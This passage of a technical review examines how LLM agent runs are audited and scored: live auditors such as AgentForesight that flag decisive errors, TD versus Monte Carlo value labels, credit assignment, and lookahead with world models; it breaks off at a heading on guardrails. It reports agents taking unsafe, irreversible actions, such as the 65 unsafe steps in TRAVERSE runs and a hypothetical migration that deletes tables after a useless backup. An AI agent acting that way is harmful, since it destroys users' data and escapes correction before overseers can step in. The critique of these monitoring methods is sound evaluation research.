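Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained AgentForesight from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It first learned from pairs of run prefixes that differ by one step. The model was taught to let the run continue when the prefix stopped just before the decisive error, and to raise an alarm when the prefix included it. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for naming a step close to the labelled error and penalised it for false alarms and missed errors.

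The test set had 163 failed runs and 169 successful ones. The table compares AgentForesight with the best general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The F1 score combines the share of decisive errors that the auditor located exactly with the share of its alarms that exactly located a decisive error.

| Measure | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| F1, mathematics | 77.4 | 50.3 |
| F1, coding | 78.9 | 49.3 |
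| F1, open-ended agent tasks | 48.7 | 41.8 |
| F1, all tasks | 66.4 | 46.6 |
| False-alarm rate | 2.4% | 43.2% |

AgentForesight located 97 decisive errors and DeepSeek-V4-Pro located 88, a much smaller gap than one would expect from their F1 scores. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro had raised as few false alarms as AgentForesight, its F1 would have been about 57.

Training on the labels seems to have helped the model locate errors, while the two-stage method mostly reduced false alarms. The same small model, trained only to imitate the correct verdicts, reached an F1 of 61.0 but raised false alarms on 37.9% of successful runs.

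False alarms are a particular problem for live auditors because every step gives them another chance to raise one. Runs in this collection averaged 11.5 steps. If every step carried the same independent risk of a false alarm, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's risk would be about 5% per step, and it would interrupt nearly every successful 100-step run. AgentForesight would interrupt about 19% of them. Real risks aren't independent, but a low false-alarm rate on short runs doesn't guarantee a low rate on long ones.

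The successful test runs were also unusually clean, because Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had removed any with a tool error or a step that an LLM judge flagged as off course. Ordinary successful runs contain more mistakes that the agent later fixes, and these could trigger more false alarms. Three of AgentForesight's four false alarms came in mathematics runs where an agent was correcting itself.

AgentForesight often raises the alarm a little late. A late alarm still gets full credit in the F1 score if it names the right step. Of the 125 alarms on failed runs, 40% came at the decisive error, 35% came one turn later and 22% came later still. If the alarm has to come at the decisive error and name it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro finds 41.1% of errors and AgentForesight finds 28.8%. With one extra turn allowed, the figures are 50.9% and 49.7%, and AgentForesight has the better F1 because it raises far fewer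 false alarms. An extra turn can make an error easier to recognise by revealing the result of an action, but if the action is a command that deletes the old tables, an alarm one turn later is too late to prevent the deletion.

The weak result on open-ended tasks is probably the best guide to performance on natural mistakes, because most failures in that group occurred naturally, whereas the researchers inserted most of the errors in mathematics and all of those in coding. But the labels for open-ended tasks are less certain, so some of the apparent misses may be labelling mistakes.

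AgentForesight's results on Who&When are inconclusive. Its reported step accuracy is 57.7%, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, and no single total fits every model's results. Each score therefore probably covers only the runs on which that model raised an alarm. If so, the two models located almost the same number of errors.

To test whether alarms could help failed runs succeed, the researchers returned each run to the step the auditor had flagged and gave the agent the diagnosis. Agents then solved 65.6% of the tasks with AgentForesight's diagnoses, 60.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's and 44.2% with GPT-4.1's. The reported comparison has no control in which the agent resumes from the same step without a diagnosis. More than half of the failed runs in the full collection had been successful until the researchers inserted an error, so retrying from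 that step without a diagnosis might often be enough.

The researchers also tested AgentDebug, a method for diagnosing finished runs. It got an F1 of 9.6 with the whole run in view, and zero on mathematics. They attribute this to its training on runs already known to have failed, but the model they tested was the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B with AgentDebug's prompt and no further training. With a prompt for live auditing, the same model scored 21.1. The low score therefore reflects a small model using an unsuitable prompt, and doesn't show that training on finished runs makes an auditor worse. A fair comparison would train two copies of the same model on the same labels, one with complete runs and the other with prefixes.

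### Early errors and hindsight

The available evidence is mixed on whether early errors are harder to find. In TRAVERSE, first mistakes come earlier in command-line runs than in software runs of similar length, but all six judges located them more often in the command-line runs. In AgentForesight's tests, scores were lowest on the open-ended tasks, where errors come early, and highest on coding, where they come late. Neither comparison isolates the effect of an error's position, because the tasks also differ in how much feedback they give and, in AgentForesight's case, in how the researchers labelled the errors.

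Hindsight is another problem, because it is hard to ignore how a run ended once you have read it. This affects early labels most, since more of the run comes after an early step. Rahman and colleagues told annotators to judge a step on the evidence available at that point, but in the biological tasks, the annotation screen showed them the full run, the correct answer and the agent's answer. Fan and colleagues' prompt for LLM judges also warns against hindsight but includes the complete run.

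In the earlier example, an agent has to choose between two similarly named database copies, one of them corrupt. An annotator who has read about the failed migration can easily mark that choice as the decisive error. If nothing at step 1 distinguished the copies, a live auditor would be right, on the evidence available, to raise no alarm, but the benchmark would count that as a miss. The label would be fair if the agent could have inspected the copies with little effort and should have done so. The error would then be not inspecting them, which a live auditor could notice without knowing which copy was corrupt.

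Labels based on failure can also leave out bad early actions. Who&When contains only failed runs, so it would exclude the original migration, in which the tests pass and nobody discovers the useless backup. TRAVERSE includes successful runs, but its labels still concern progress on the task. In a separate safety audit of the same runs, an LLM judge found 65 unsafe actions, none necessary and three-quarters irreversible. TRAVERSE's progress labels had marked 54% of those steps as correct. An evaluator trained on such labels could learn to approve an action like the one at step 4.

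Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight by having one group of annotators judge each step before seeing the next, and another group judge the same steps after reading the whole run. If the groups disagreed most about the first few steps, some of the apparent weakness of evaluators on early steps would come from labels made with hindsight. If the groups agreed on those steps, hindsight would explain much less of why live auditors miss early errors.

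## Training trials with temporal-difference learning and less noisy labels

An early step's Monte Carlo label depends on a few outcomes many steps later, so it is noisy and takes a lot of compute to produce. Researchers have tried to get better labels from the same runs by also using what happened at the steps in between. The main method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains a value model on its own estimate for a later step. In several trials, researchers report that agents trained or guided by less noisy labels succeed more often, but those results don't show whether the evaluator became more accurate at early steps.

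### Learning from the next step

The value of a prefix is the average of the values that could come next. An accurate value model's estimates, written $\hat{V}$, should have the same property, so the estimate for $h_{t+1}$ can serve as a target for $h_t$. TD learning moves the earlier estimate a little towards the later one:

$$\hat{V}(h_t) \leftarrow \hat{V}(h_t) + \alpha\left[\hat{V}(h_{t+1}) - \hat{V}(h_t)\right].$$

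The step size $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and the difference in brackets is the *TD error*. At the last step, the outcome $Y$ replaces $\hat{V}(h_{t+1})$. Monte Carlo learning uses $Y$ as the target at every step. Suppose the estimate for the migration is 0.70 before step 4 and 0.80 after the copy command finishes. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the update raises the first estimate to 0.71. This update can happen 91 steps before the tests run.

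Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* shows the advantage with eight short runs through two states, A and B. One run starts in A, moves to B and fails. The other seven start in B, and six of them succeed. Monte Carlo averaging and TD learning both give B a value of 0.75, because six of the eight runs through B succeed. Monte Carlo averaging gives A a value of 0, because the only run through A failed. TD learning, applied repeatedly to the same eight runs, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B, which has that value.

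Monte Carlo averaging uses only one of the eight runs to estimate the value of A. If A always leads to B, and the chance of success from B doesn't depend on how the run got there, TD learning can use all eight. If the true value is 0.75, this reduces the standard error of the estimate for A from 0.43 to 0.15.

But suppose A is the live file copy and B is "backup finished, ready to migrate". If a bad backup makes the rest of the job riskier, the failure after A was real evidence against the live copy. TD learning loses that evidence by averaging, because state B doesn't record which kind of backup the agent made.

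### Histories that never repeat

To avoid that mistake, the state has to include the agent's whole history, but then two runs rarely share a state. Choudhury pooled runs only where the history and the action matched exactly. Each round of training used 10,000 runs from a training set of 3,257 games, or about three per game if spread evenly. Runs of the same game start from the same state and then diverge, so exact matching helps the first actions most, but three outcomes are still very few.

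*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) pooled runs in a search tree, merged actions with identical text, and left states with few visits out of the training data. Every visit to a state also counts as a visit to the states before it, so this filter mainly removes later states. Using the resulting value model to choose the best of five runs raised the average score over nine agent tasks from 52.7 to 61.5, compared with 54.7 for a different kind of evaluator trained only on final results. The method should produce better labels for early states, but the researchers tested it by task scores, which don't show how accurate its early estimates were.

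A neural network gives similar scores to similar texts, so it can pool information across texts that don't match exactly. This pooling also happens with Monte Carlo targets, but TD learning goes further by using the pooled estimate for one step in the target for the step before.

However, similar transcripts can describe different situations. Zhang proves that the history, the action and the outcome may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or harmed. In the proof, two worlds produce identical records, but the action raises the chance of success by one half in one world and lowers it by one half in the other. The migration agent that picks one of two similarly named database copies faces a milder version of this problem. A network that treats the two kinds of prefix as the same will value both at 0.5, although their true values are 1 and 0.

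### Slow news and inherited errors

One drawback of TD learning is that an error in the estimate for step 5 makes the target for step 4 wrong too. Monte Carlo targets are noisy but don't have this bias.

Second, TD learning is slow to carry the outcome back to the estimates for early states. Suppose every run passes through the same ten states and succeeds, and all the estimates start at zero. The first run changes only the last state's estimate, because the targets for the other nine are still zero. The second run changes the last two. With a step size of 0.1, the first state's estimate takes about 100 runs to reach 0.5 with TD learning and seven with Monte Carlo learning. With 100 states, TD learning would take about 1,000 runs, while Monte Carlo learning would still take seven.

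Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that the number of updates TD learning needs to correct a bias can grow exponentially with the delay before the reward. This happens in the ten-state example if each estimate is a plain average of all its past targets, including the outdated ones. The first state's estimate then takes about 9,000 runs to reach 0.5, and with 20 states it takes nearly 200 million.

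Delay also causes problems for Monte Carlo learning. Each estimate has to average over every future that could follow. A single delayed reward also makes the estimates for some states noisier, and the number of these states can also grow exponentially.

RUDDER moves the reward closer to the actions that earned it. It trains a network on complete runs to predict the final result after every step, and uses each change in the prediction as the reward for that step. If the prediction rises from 0.70 to 0.76 when the agent chooses the live copy, step 4 gets a reward of +0.06. With perfect predictions, the expected future reward is always zero, so judging an action only requires averaging its immediate reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving rewards doesn't change which policies are best, even when the predictions are imperfect. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned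 exponentially faster than TD methods and significantly faster than Monte Carlo learning.

RUDDER gives step 4 the right reward only if its prediction changes correctly at that step, so judging an early action depends on a forecast that is still hard to make. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also describe an "explaining away" problem, in which later states contain the effects of earlier actions and the network learns to rely on those states alone. In the migration, the network could learn to base its prediction on the test results at step 95 and never learn that the backup command matters.

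### How far back the outcome reaches

Most researchers use a compromise between the two kinds of target, controlled by a setting $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If $k$ steps separate the step in question from the last one, the target is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda^{i-1}\,\hat{V}(h_{t+i}) + \lambda^{k}\,Y.$$

Setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the next estimate, as in the basic TD update, while $\lambda = 1$ uses only the outcome, as in Monte Carlo learning. For values in between, the earlier the step, the less weight the outcome gets.

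| $\lambda$ | Outcome's weight 10 steps back | 50 steps back | 100 steps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rest of the weight goes to the value model's own later estimates. If all of those are too high by 0.1, then with $\lambda = 0.95$ the target is too high by 0.04 ten steps before the end of the run and by 0.099 a hundred steps before the end, which is almost the whole error. Giving the outcome a weight of only 0.006 does harm while the model is still learning, but it would do none if the later estimates were already accurate, because they would reflect the information in the outcome.

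The problem is worse when a value model scores every token, since a long solution has thousands of them. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a model to write long chains of reasoning. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

They traced the collapse to two faults. First, the value model had started as a copy of a reward model, which had learned to score only finished answers and gave low scores to incomplete ones. The value model's estimates therefore rose as an answer got longer, even if the reasoning was no better. PPO computes an action's advantage by adding up TD errors from that point on, with weights that shrink by a factor of $\lambda$ each time, so the steady rise made early tokens look better than they were. This encouraged the policy to stop sooner. Second, the usual setting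 of $\lambda = 0.95$ left early tokens with almost no direct signal from the outcome.

Even a small upward drift in scores can exceed the real differences between actions. Yao and colleagues' rubric scores rose by about 0.005 per step during coding runs. If a training method used such scores as values with $\lambda = 0.95$, the drift alone would add about 0.09 to the advantage of an early action, while the typical real effect of a step in the earlier example of a 100-step run was 0.05.

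Yuan and colleagues made two changes. They first trained the value model on answers from a fixed policy, using the actual outcomes as targets. Then, during PPO training, they used $\lambda = 1$ for the value model's targets and kept $\lambda = 0.95$ for the policy's advantages. The score on AIME problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0, and they found in ablations that both changes were essential.

The remedy for poor early values in this case was to stop using TD targets for the value model. Yuan and colleagues argue that the usual reason for TD learning, to reduce noise, is weaker when a run has one reward at the end instead of many that add up. They also argue that a separately trained value model adds no bias to the policy's updates, which is correct for the estimate that PPO subtracts as a baseline. But with $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantage also includes estimates for later steps, and errors in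 those still affect the policy's updates.

The study examined early positions by plotting the value model's estimates and advantages against token position. The plots show the bias, but they don't compare the estimates with success rates from repeated continuations. The AIME score shows that training worked much better, so we can infer that early estimates improved. *VAPO* (2025) used both changes in a later training method. *CVPO* (2026) still lists imprecise feedback as a weakness of methods that use value models.

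### Borrowing from the next label

Sun and colleagues more cautiously kept Monte Carlo labels and mixed each one with the label for the next step. Their label for $h_t$ is $c\,\hat{V}_t + (1-c)\,\hat{V}_{t+1}$, where each $\hat{V}$ is a success rate from $N$ continuations and $c$ is a weight. The mixed label is still correct on average, because the next step's value equals the current one's on average.

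How much the mixture helps depends on how much the step changes the value. Let $D$ be the expected squared change. The label's variance is then

$$c^2\,\frac{V(1-V)}{N} + (1-c)^2\,\frac{V(1-V) + (N-1)D}{N}.$$

With eight continuations, a value of 0.5 and $D = 0.0025$, the average for a 100-step run, equal weights would cut the variance by 48%, and $c = 0.9$ would cut it by 18%. But at a step that decides the whole outcome, $D$ is 0.25, and equal weights would more than double the variance. Using the next label therefore works best at steps that hardly affect the outcome. Sun and colleagues therefore estimate the variance and choose $c$ separately for each step. In their simulation, this helps about as much as running 25% more continuations.

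In tests on 500 competition mathematics problems, the resulting evaluators chose one of 32 finished solutions to each problem. With one base model, mixing the labels raised the share of correct choices from 23.6% to 25.8%; a perfect selector would have reached 40.4%. With a stronger base model, the share was 29.0% with or without mixing. In beam search, mixing added 0.8 points with the first model and 1.4 with the second.

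Early steps should benefit most on average, because labels are noisiest where the outcome is most uncertain. This is an inference from the formula. The experiments don't confirm it, because they counted correct final answers, and an improvement at late steps could have produced the same gains.

### Temporal-difference targets for agents

Two research groups used the name AgentPRM for value models that guide agents. Choudhury's version, which uses Monte Carlo targets, raised a small model's success rate in ALFWorld from 64.9% to 88.1% over three rounds of training. When the agent also proposed 16 actions at every turn and took the highest-scoring one, it succeeded in 91.0% of games. The value model chose among opening moves as well as later ones, so its early judgements affected the result, but we can't tell how much from the success rate. The study also has no TD version for comparison.

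In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) used TD targets with $\lambda = 0.95$. They also trained their model to match the change in value from one step to the next, which they call progress. They compared this model with one trained on Monte Carlo labels, on a shopping website (WebShop) and a grid world (BabyAI). In the table, the evaluator either chose the best of 64 finished runs or guided a beam search. The WebShop figures are success rates and the BabyAI figures are average rewards, both out of 100.

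| Task | Most rounds per run | Best of 64: Monte Carlo, TD | Beam search: Monte Carlo, TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 6 | 72.0, 74.0 | 70.5, 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 20 | 93.1, 94.4 | 88.3, 89.8 |

The TD version performed better than the Monte Carlo version in all four comparisons, and the Monte Carlo version needed 1.9 times as many sampled tokens on WebShop and 2.8 times as many on BabyAI. The token savings are the stronger result, because each test had at most 100 tasks and most of the performance gaps are small.

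The Monte Carlo labels were also unusually crude. Xi and colleagues continued the run 16 times from each step and labelled the step 1 if *any* continuation succeeded. A prefix with a 5% chance of success gets that label 56% of the time, and one with a 20% chance gets it 97% of the time. Such labels give little information about early prefixes, because an agent can usually still find some way to succeed. It would have been fairer to compare against the fraction of successful continuations, which Sun and colleagues used.

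Another baseline comes closer to a test of TD learning on the same kind of data. It labels every step with the final result of its run, which amounts to $\lambda = 1$. In the same beam search, it scored 54.5 on WebShop against 76.0 for the TD version, and 44.3 against 56.7 on TextCraft, a crafting game. On BabyAI the scores were close, at 89.1 and 89.8. But the TD version also had the extra training on progress, and removing that lowered its results, so TD targets don't account for the whole difference.

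These runs are too short to test the long delays that cause TD learning the most trouble. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the outcome has a weight of 0.77 at the first step of a six-round run and 0.38 at the first step of a 20-round run. At step 4 of the migration, the weight would be 0.007. Beam search uses early scores, but the published comparison doesn't separate early choices from late ones.

The OpenHands critic was also trained with TD targets, and it did no better than chance 20 steps into much longer coding runs. This result doesn't show that TD learning caused the poor performance, because no one has published the same test for an otherwise identical critic trained with Monte Carlo targets.

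### Credit from the correct answer

The next two methods avoid training a value model. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained agents to answer questions that need many searches, with up to 60 tool calls per run. The correct answer is known during training, so they used a frozen copy of the original model to measure how predictable that answer was after each tool call. If $d_k$ is the remaining gap, meaning the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens plus a small constant, the credit for the next call is

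$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

This is a TD error in which the value measures how close the transcript is to revealing the answer instead of the agent's chance of success. The sum of the credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't get more credit by making pointless calls.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore gave each call a weighted average of the credits for that call and the next two. They added this average to the credit from GRPO, a common training method that scores a whole run against other attempts at the same task and gives every action in the run the same credit.

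On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2% before training, 30.0% after ordinary GRPO and 35.6% after TRACE. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 8.4%, 36.4% and 42.6%. Only the training method differed, so these comparisons are cleaner than most.

Tao and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from giving early searches their proper share of the credit, because accuracy fell to 30.0% when they switched off the credits for single calls. But this removed the credit from late calls as well as early ones, so the result doesn't show that the early ones were responsible. Spreading credit over the longest span they tried lowered accuracy to 28.9%, below ordinary GRPO. They trained each variant only once, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

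The formula also gives more credit to late calls. Reducing the answer's average negative log-probability from 0.2 to 0.1 earns a credit of 0.41, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. This makes sense for search, where the last document often settles the question. But if an agent makes a backup at step 4 and needs it at step 60, the benefit comes far outside a three-call window, and making the backup doesn't make any answer more predictable. In TRACE, the backup would get its credit almost entirely from the final outcome, as in ordinary GRPO.

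Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, look back from the end of the run. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model a successful final result and measures how probable each earlier action becomes. The idea has a sound basis in Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{\Pr(a \mid h, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid h)} = \frac{Q^{\pi}(h,a)}{V^{\pi}(h)}.$$

At step 4 of the migration, the live copy has a ratio of 0.76/0.70, or 1.09, and the export has a ratio of 0.64/0.70, or 0.91. The live copy appears slightly more often in successful runs than in runs overall, so it should get slightly more credit.

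HCAPO only approximates this ratio. It replaces the denominator, the ordinary probability of the action, with the average hindsight score of all the actions in the same run. The score for step 4 then depends on how the action compares with the one at step 60 in predictability, rather than with the other options at step 4. A routine command could get a high score just because any model would be likely to issue it, while an early choice among several sensible plans could get a low one.

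With a seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO reached success rates of 91.4% on ALFWorld and 73.8% on WebShop, compared with 77.6% and 66.1% for GRPO. Its lead over GiGPO, which pools actions taken from matching states, was only 0.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.0 on WebShop, less than the variation between training runs. Tan and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers, though they used the same experimental settings.

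The same figures suggest that the benefit of a learned value model depends on model size. In ALFWorld, PPO, which trains a value model, scored 80.4% to GRPO's 77.6% with seven billion parameters, but only 54.4% to GRPO's 72.8% with 1.5 billion.

Tan and colleagues also report that HCAPO removes redundant actions and shortens WebShop runs from about 7.8 steps to 5.8. The shorter runs are a real change in behaviour, but the drop in redundant actions doesn't independently confirm that HCAPO's hindsight scores are right, because Tan and colleagues define an action as redundant if its score is low. One could check the scores independently by replaying runs without the low-scoring actions and seeing whether they still succeed.

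### Scores with a reliability estimate

If early scores can't be made accurate, it would still help to know which ones to trust. The value model that Li and colleagues trained gives two numbers for each prefix, an estimated chance of success $\mu$ and a concentration $\kappa$, which is higher when the model is surer of that estimate. Together they define a distribution over the possible true values, with standard deviation

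$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

For an estimate of 0.6, a concentration of 4 gives a standard deviation of 0.22, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.05.

This can separate two situations that would get the same ordinary score. If the outcome after some prefix really is a coin toss, about 8 of 16 continuations will succeed each time, and the model can learn an estimate of 0.5 with high concentration. Now suppose the agent has picked one of the two database copies and the text doesn't show which is intact. Either all 16 continuations succeed or none do, so the best estimate is again 0.5, but the concentration should be very low. A reviewer could settle the second case by inspecting the copy or running one continuation, whereas more checking wouldn't make the coin toss any easier to predict.

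Li and colleagues tested the model on mathematics problems with images. When it chose among 16 solutions and marked down those with many uncertain steps, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher than with a standard value model. Its ability to detect wrong steps hardly changed. They also used the reliability estimates to decide when to stop generating solutions and which uncertain step to restart from. This slightly raised accuracy and used 17–34% fewer tokens than always generating 16 solutions.

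To test whether the estimates were useful, the researchers replaced them with $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, which can be computed from an ordinary score alone. Accuracy fell on all four benchmarks with both base models, in one case from 26.0% to 22.4%. The learned concentration therefore adds information beyond how close the score is to 0.5.

These results come from complete solutions to mathematics problems, so they don't show whether the model's reliability estimates are accurate at early steps. For agents, researchers would need to check that early prefixes with low concentration have larger errors. They would also need to check those with high concentration, since a model that is confidently wrong about set-up actions would be worse than one with no reliability estimate.

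### How to test early accuracy directly

The missing experiment would train two value models on the same agent runs, changing only $\lambda$. Researchers would then restart the agent from prefixes at several fixed steps and compare each model's predictions with the measured success rate at each step. They should also continue from pairs of alternative actions at the same prefix, to test whether the models rank actions correctly.

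This test is practical for short tasks. In ALFWorld, 100 continuations from each of 50 early prefixes would take 5,000 partial runs, half the number of runs Choudhury collected for one round of training. If TD targets reduced the error at step 2 of shorter games but increased it at step 2 of longer ones, the likely cause would be errors inherited from later value estimates or the slow spread of outcome information back to early steps, and a higher $\lambda$ should help. If neither model could rank the early actions, changing $\lambda$ would probably not be enough, and the evaluator would need information that the prefix doesn't contain.

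## Trials of looking ahead before judging

An evaluator that can't judge step 4 of the migration from the transcript alone might do better if it first saw some of what happens next. *Lookahead* means producing some of what follows an action, judging it, and using that judgement to score the action.

To score action $a$ after prefix $h_t$, a simple version produces $m$ possible futures that begin with $a$ and last $n$ steps. It then averages the value model's estimates at the end of each:

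$$\hat{Q}_n(h_t,a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\hat{V}\left(h^{(i)}_{t+n}\right).$$

If the simulated futures run to the outcome, the resulting score is a Monte Carlo label. A perfect evaluator would gain nothing from lookahead, because its score for an action would already equal the average of the values that could follow. Lookahead helps a real evaluator only if the evaluator is more accurate later in the run, and that gain outweighs the errors in the simulated future.

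A short lookahead can be less noisy than a complete continuation. In the 100-step run from the earlier example, where the agent succeeds half the time, the values ten steps ahead have a variance of about 0.025. Averaging over 16 lookaheads gives a standard error of 0.04, compared with 0.125 for 16 complete continuations. But as in TD learning, any error in the value model's later estimates carries over into the earlier score.

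### Three ways to produce a future

The most faithful way to look ahead is to save the state and let the agent continue from it. Yue, Dong and colleagues (2025) do this for mathematics in *Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward*. They cut a model's reasoning at words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin a new step, and make the model answer immediately at each cut. A step's reward is the change in the share of correct answers. Most steps don't change this share, so the researchers also give such a step discounted credit for the next large change within a few steps. Training on these rewards made solutions much shorter without reducing accuracy. But the scores measure what the model could answer at that point, and an early step can be valuable long before the model can answer correctly.

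*DeltaBox* (2026) is a system that saves and restores an agent's working environment within milliseconds. Continuing from a saved state avoids repeating the steps before it. *R²-Searcher* (2026) calculates that if the branching points are spread evenly over a run of $D$ steps that uses $B$ compute, the average branch uses $B(D-1)/2D$, or just under half as much as a full run. This saves little for early actions, since a branch from step 4 of a 100-step run uses 96% of the compute of a full run.

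A search over branches uses more of its budget on the branches that look best. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell et al., 2024) describes a simple form for mathematics. Its lookahead search works like beam search, except that it continues each candidate for up to $k$ more steps before scoring it. With $k = 4$, each score requires up to five generated steps instead of one, so the same budget covers about a fifth as many candidates.

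The third way is to predict what the environment would do, using a *world model*. For LLM agents this is usually another LLM, which reads the current state and a proposed action and describes the state that would follow. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such models, distinguishes those that simulate several futures for the agent to choose among from those that check an action the agent has already proposed. Both kinds let the agent consider an action, such as deleting a table, without carrying it out.

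### How far ahead to look

Errors in a simulated future accumulate. If each simulated step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 10-step forecast has a $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, chance of being right at every step. For a 50-step forecast, the chance is 36%.

A moderate depth can therefore work better than a deep one. Suppose an evaluator picks the better of two actions 55% of the time without lookahead, and each correctly simulated step adds four percentage points, up to 95% after ten steps. Suppose also that a single wrong step reduces it to guessing. If $q$ is the chance that a simulated step is right and $a_n$ is the evaluator's accuracy after a correct $n$-step forecast, it picks the better action with probability

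$$\tfrac{1}{2} + q^n\left(a_n - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

| Steps simulated | Forecast wholly right, $q = 0.98$ | Better action picked, $q = 0.98$ | Better action picked, $q = 0.90$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 98% | 59% | 58% |
| 5 | 90% | 73% | 65% |
| 10 | 82% | 87% | 66% |
| 50 | 36% | 66% | 50% |

After ten steps, further simulation adds errors but no information. Real forecasts are less regular, because some errors matter more than others. Getting the colour of a button wrong does no harm, but a wrong guess about which page has opened spoils every later step that depends on it.

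The best depth also depends on when an action's consequences appear. The bad backup at step 4 matters only if something goes wrong after the deletion at step 60. A ten-step lookahead would show the copy command finishing without an error, so the live copy would look fine. A 56-step forecast could reach the deletion, but at $q = 0.98$ it would be entirely correct only 32% of the time.

Searching more widely brings a separate problem, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours actions whose scores are too high. Suppose eight actions are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top score will be too high by about 0.14 on average, or about 0.23 with 64 actions. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) studies this bias in beam search and cites earlier work in which deeper search with a learned value function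 made an agent's choices worse.

### Web, coding and computer-use agents

WebDreamer, an early world-model system for web agents, showed that a short horizon could be best. In *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had an LLM propose several actions on a web page, discard the irrelevant ones and describe what each remaining action would change. GPT-4o then scored each imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent took the action with the best average score, read the real page that followed, and repeated the process.

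The researchers compared this with an agent that acts without simulation, and with a tree search that tries actions on the real site and resets the site to go back. They ran the 233 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites.

| Method | Tasks solved | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| No lookahead | 17.6% | 68–88 seconds |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 179–234 seconds |
| Tree search on the real site | 26.2% | 749–972 seconds |

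WebDreamer solved about 14 more tasks than the plain agent, which doesn't look ahead. Tree search solved about six more than WebDreamer, which is too few to establish a difference. WebDreamer was four to five times faster than tree search but took two to three times as long as the plain agent, so the methods weren't compared at equal compute. On the shopping tasks, having the same LLM score the proposed actions directly, without simulating their results, was only slightly better than the plain agent, which suggests that simulation contributed to WebDreamer's gain.

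In a separate test on live websites, Gu and colleagues simulated one, two and three steps ahead. All three depths beat the plain agent, but one step worked best. In deeper simulations, the LLM tended to imagine helpful next actions that the predicted page didn't offer, so every option seemed to lead to success and the scores no longer separated good actions from bad. This error is worse than the independent errors in the calculation above, because averaging over more simulations wouldn't remove it.

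The quality of the world model also mattered. With an untrained 7-billion-parameter world model, WebDreamer solved 17.2% of the tasks, no more than it solved without lookahead. Training the same model on 3.1 million web interactions raised this to 21.9%.

Later systems search more, but few of their tests hold the budget constant. *Agent Alpha* (2026) used tree search for computer tasks and reached a success rate of 64.3%, compared with 54.3% for a system that also used GPT-5-mini but made three attempts and kept the best. On the tasks they solved, the tree search took 1,117 seconds on average and the other system took 313. The ten-point gain might come from judging unfinished attempts better or just from doing more work.

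*Returning to Development States* (2026) gave coding agents the same budget of one million tokens per task and compared two ways of using it: making three fresh attempts, or making one attempt and then restarting up to twice from promising saved states within it. On five tasks from TerminalBench, with five trials each, branching from saved states solved 6 of 25, and fresh attempts solved more. In a follow-up on one of those tasks, branching rescued 67% of failed attempts, while fresh attempts had an overall success rate of 38%. Useful intermediate states existed on that task, but they were too uncommon across all five for branching to do better overall.

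Five tasks are too few to be conclusive, but the result is plausible because a saved state preserves early mistakes along with early progress. If the agent misunderstood the task at step 2, every branch from step 20 starts with that misunderstanding, and only a fresh attempt avoids it.

A search can also improve results without improving how actions are judged. *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) simulates several continuations in a game and then carries out the best one exactly as it happened in the simulator. Even if every continuation begins with the same action, the method can gain by keeping a lucky result. With a stronger agent, most of the benefit came from this kind of luck. In the migration, the copy command fails one time in ten. Picking a simulated future in which it worked doesn't show whether copying live files was wise, and the real command might still fail.

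Simulation seems to help most when a judge knows little. *Augur* (2026) tested this on 50 decisions about product and policy changes. LLMs judged each decision twice, once from its title alone and once with a simulation of how people would react. GPT-5.2 got 46% right from the titles, and the simulation added 20 points. Claude Opus got 84% right from the titles, and its score fell by four points, or two cases, with the simulation. The average gain across all the models was below the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These were single decisions, not agent runs, but *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reports a consistent result for agents that have tutorials for their tasks. A tutorial may already contain much of what a one-step forecast would add.

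Agents also make poor use of forecasts that they have to request. Qian and colleagues found in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) that many agents seldom called a world model, and that more capable agents were more reluctant to call one. Agents that did call it often requested a forecast of only one possible future, or overrode the forecast with their own confident reasoning.

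### Guardrails that predict harm

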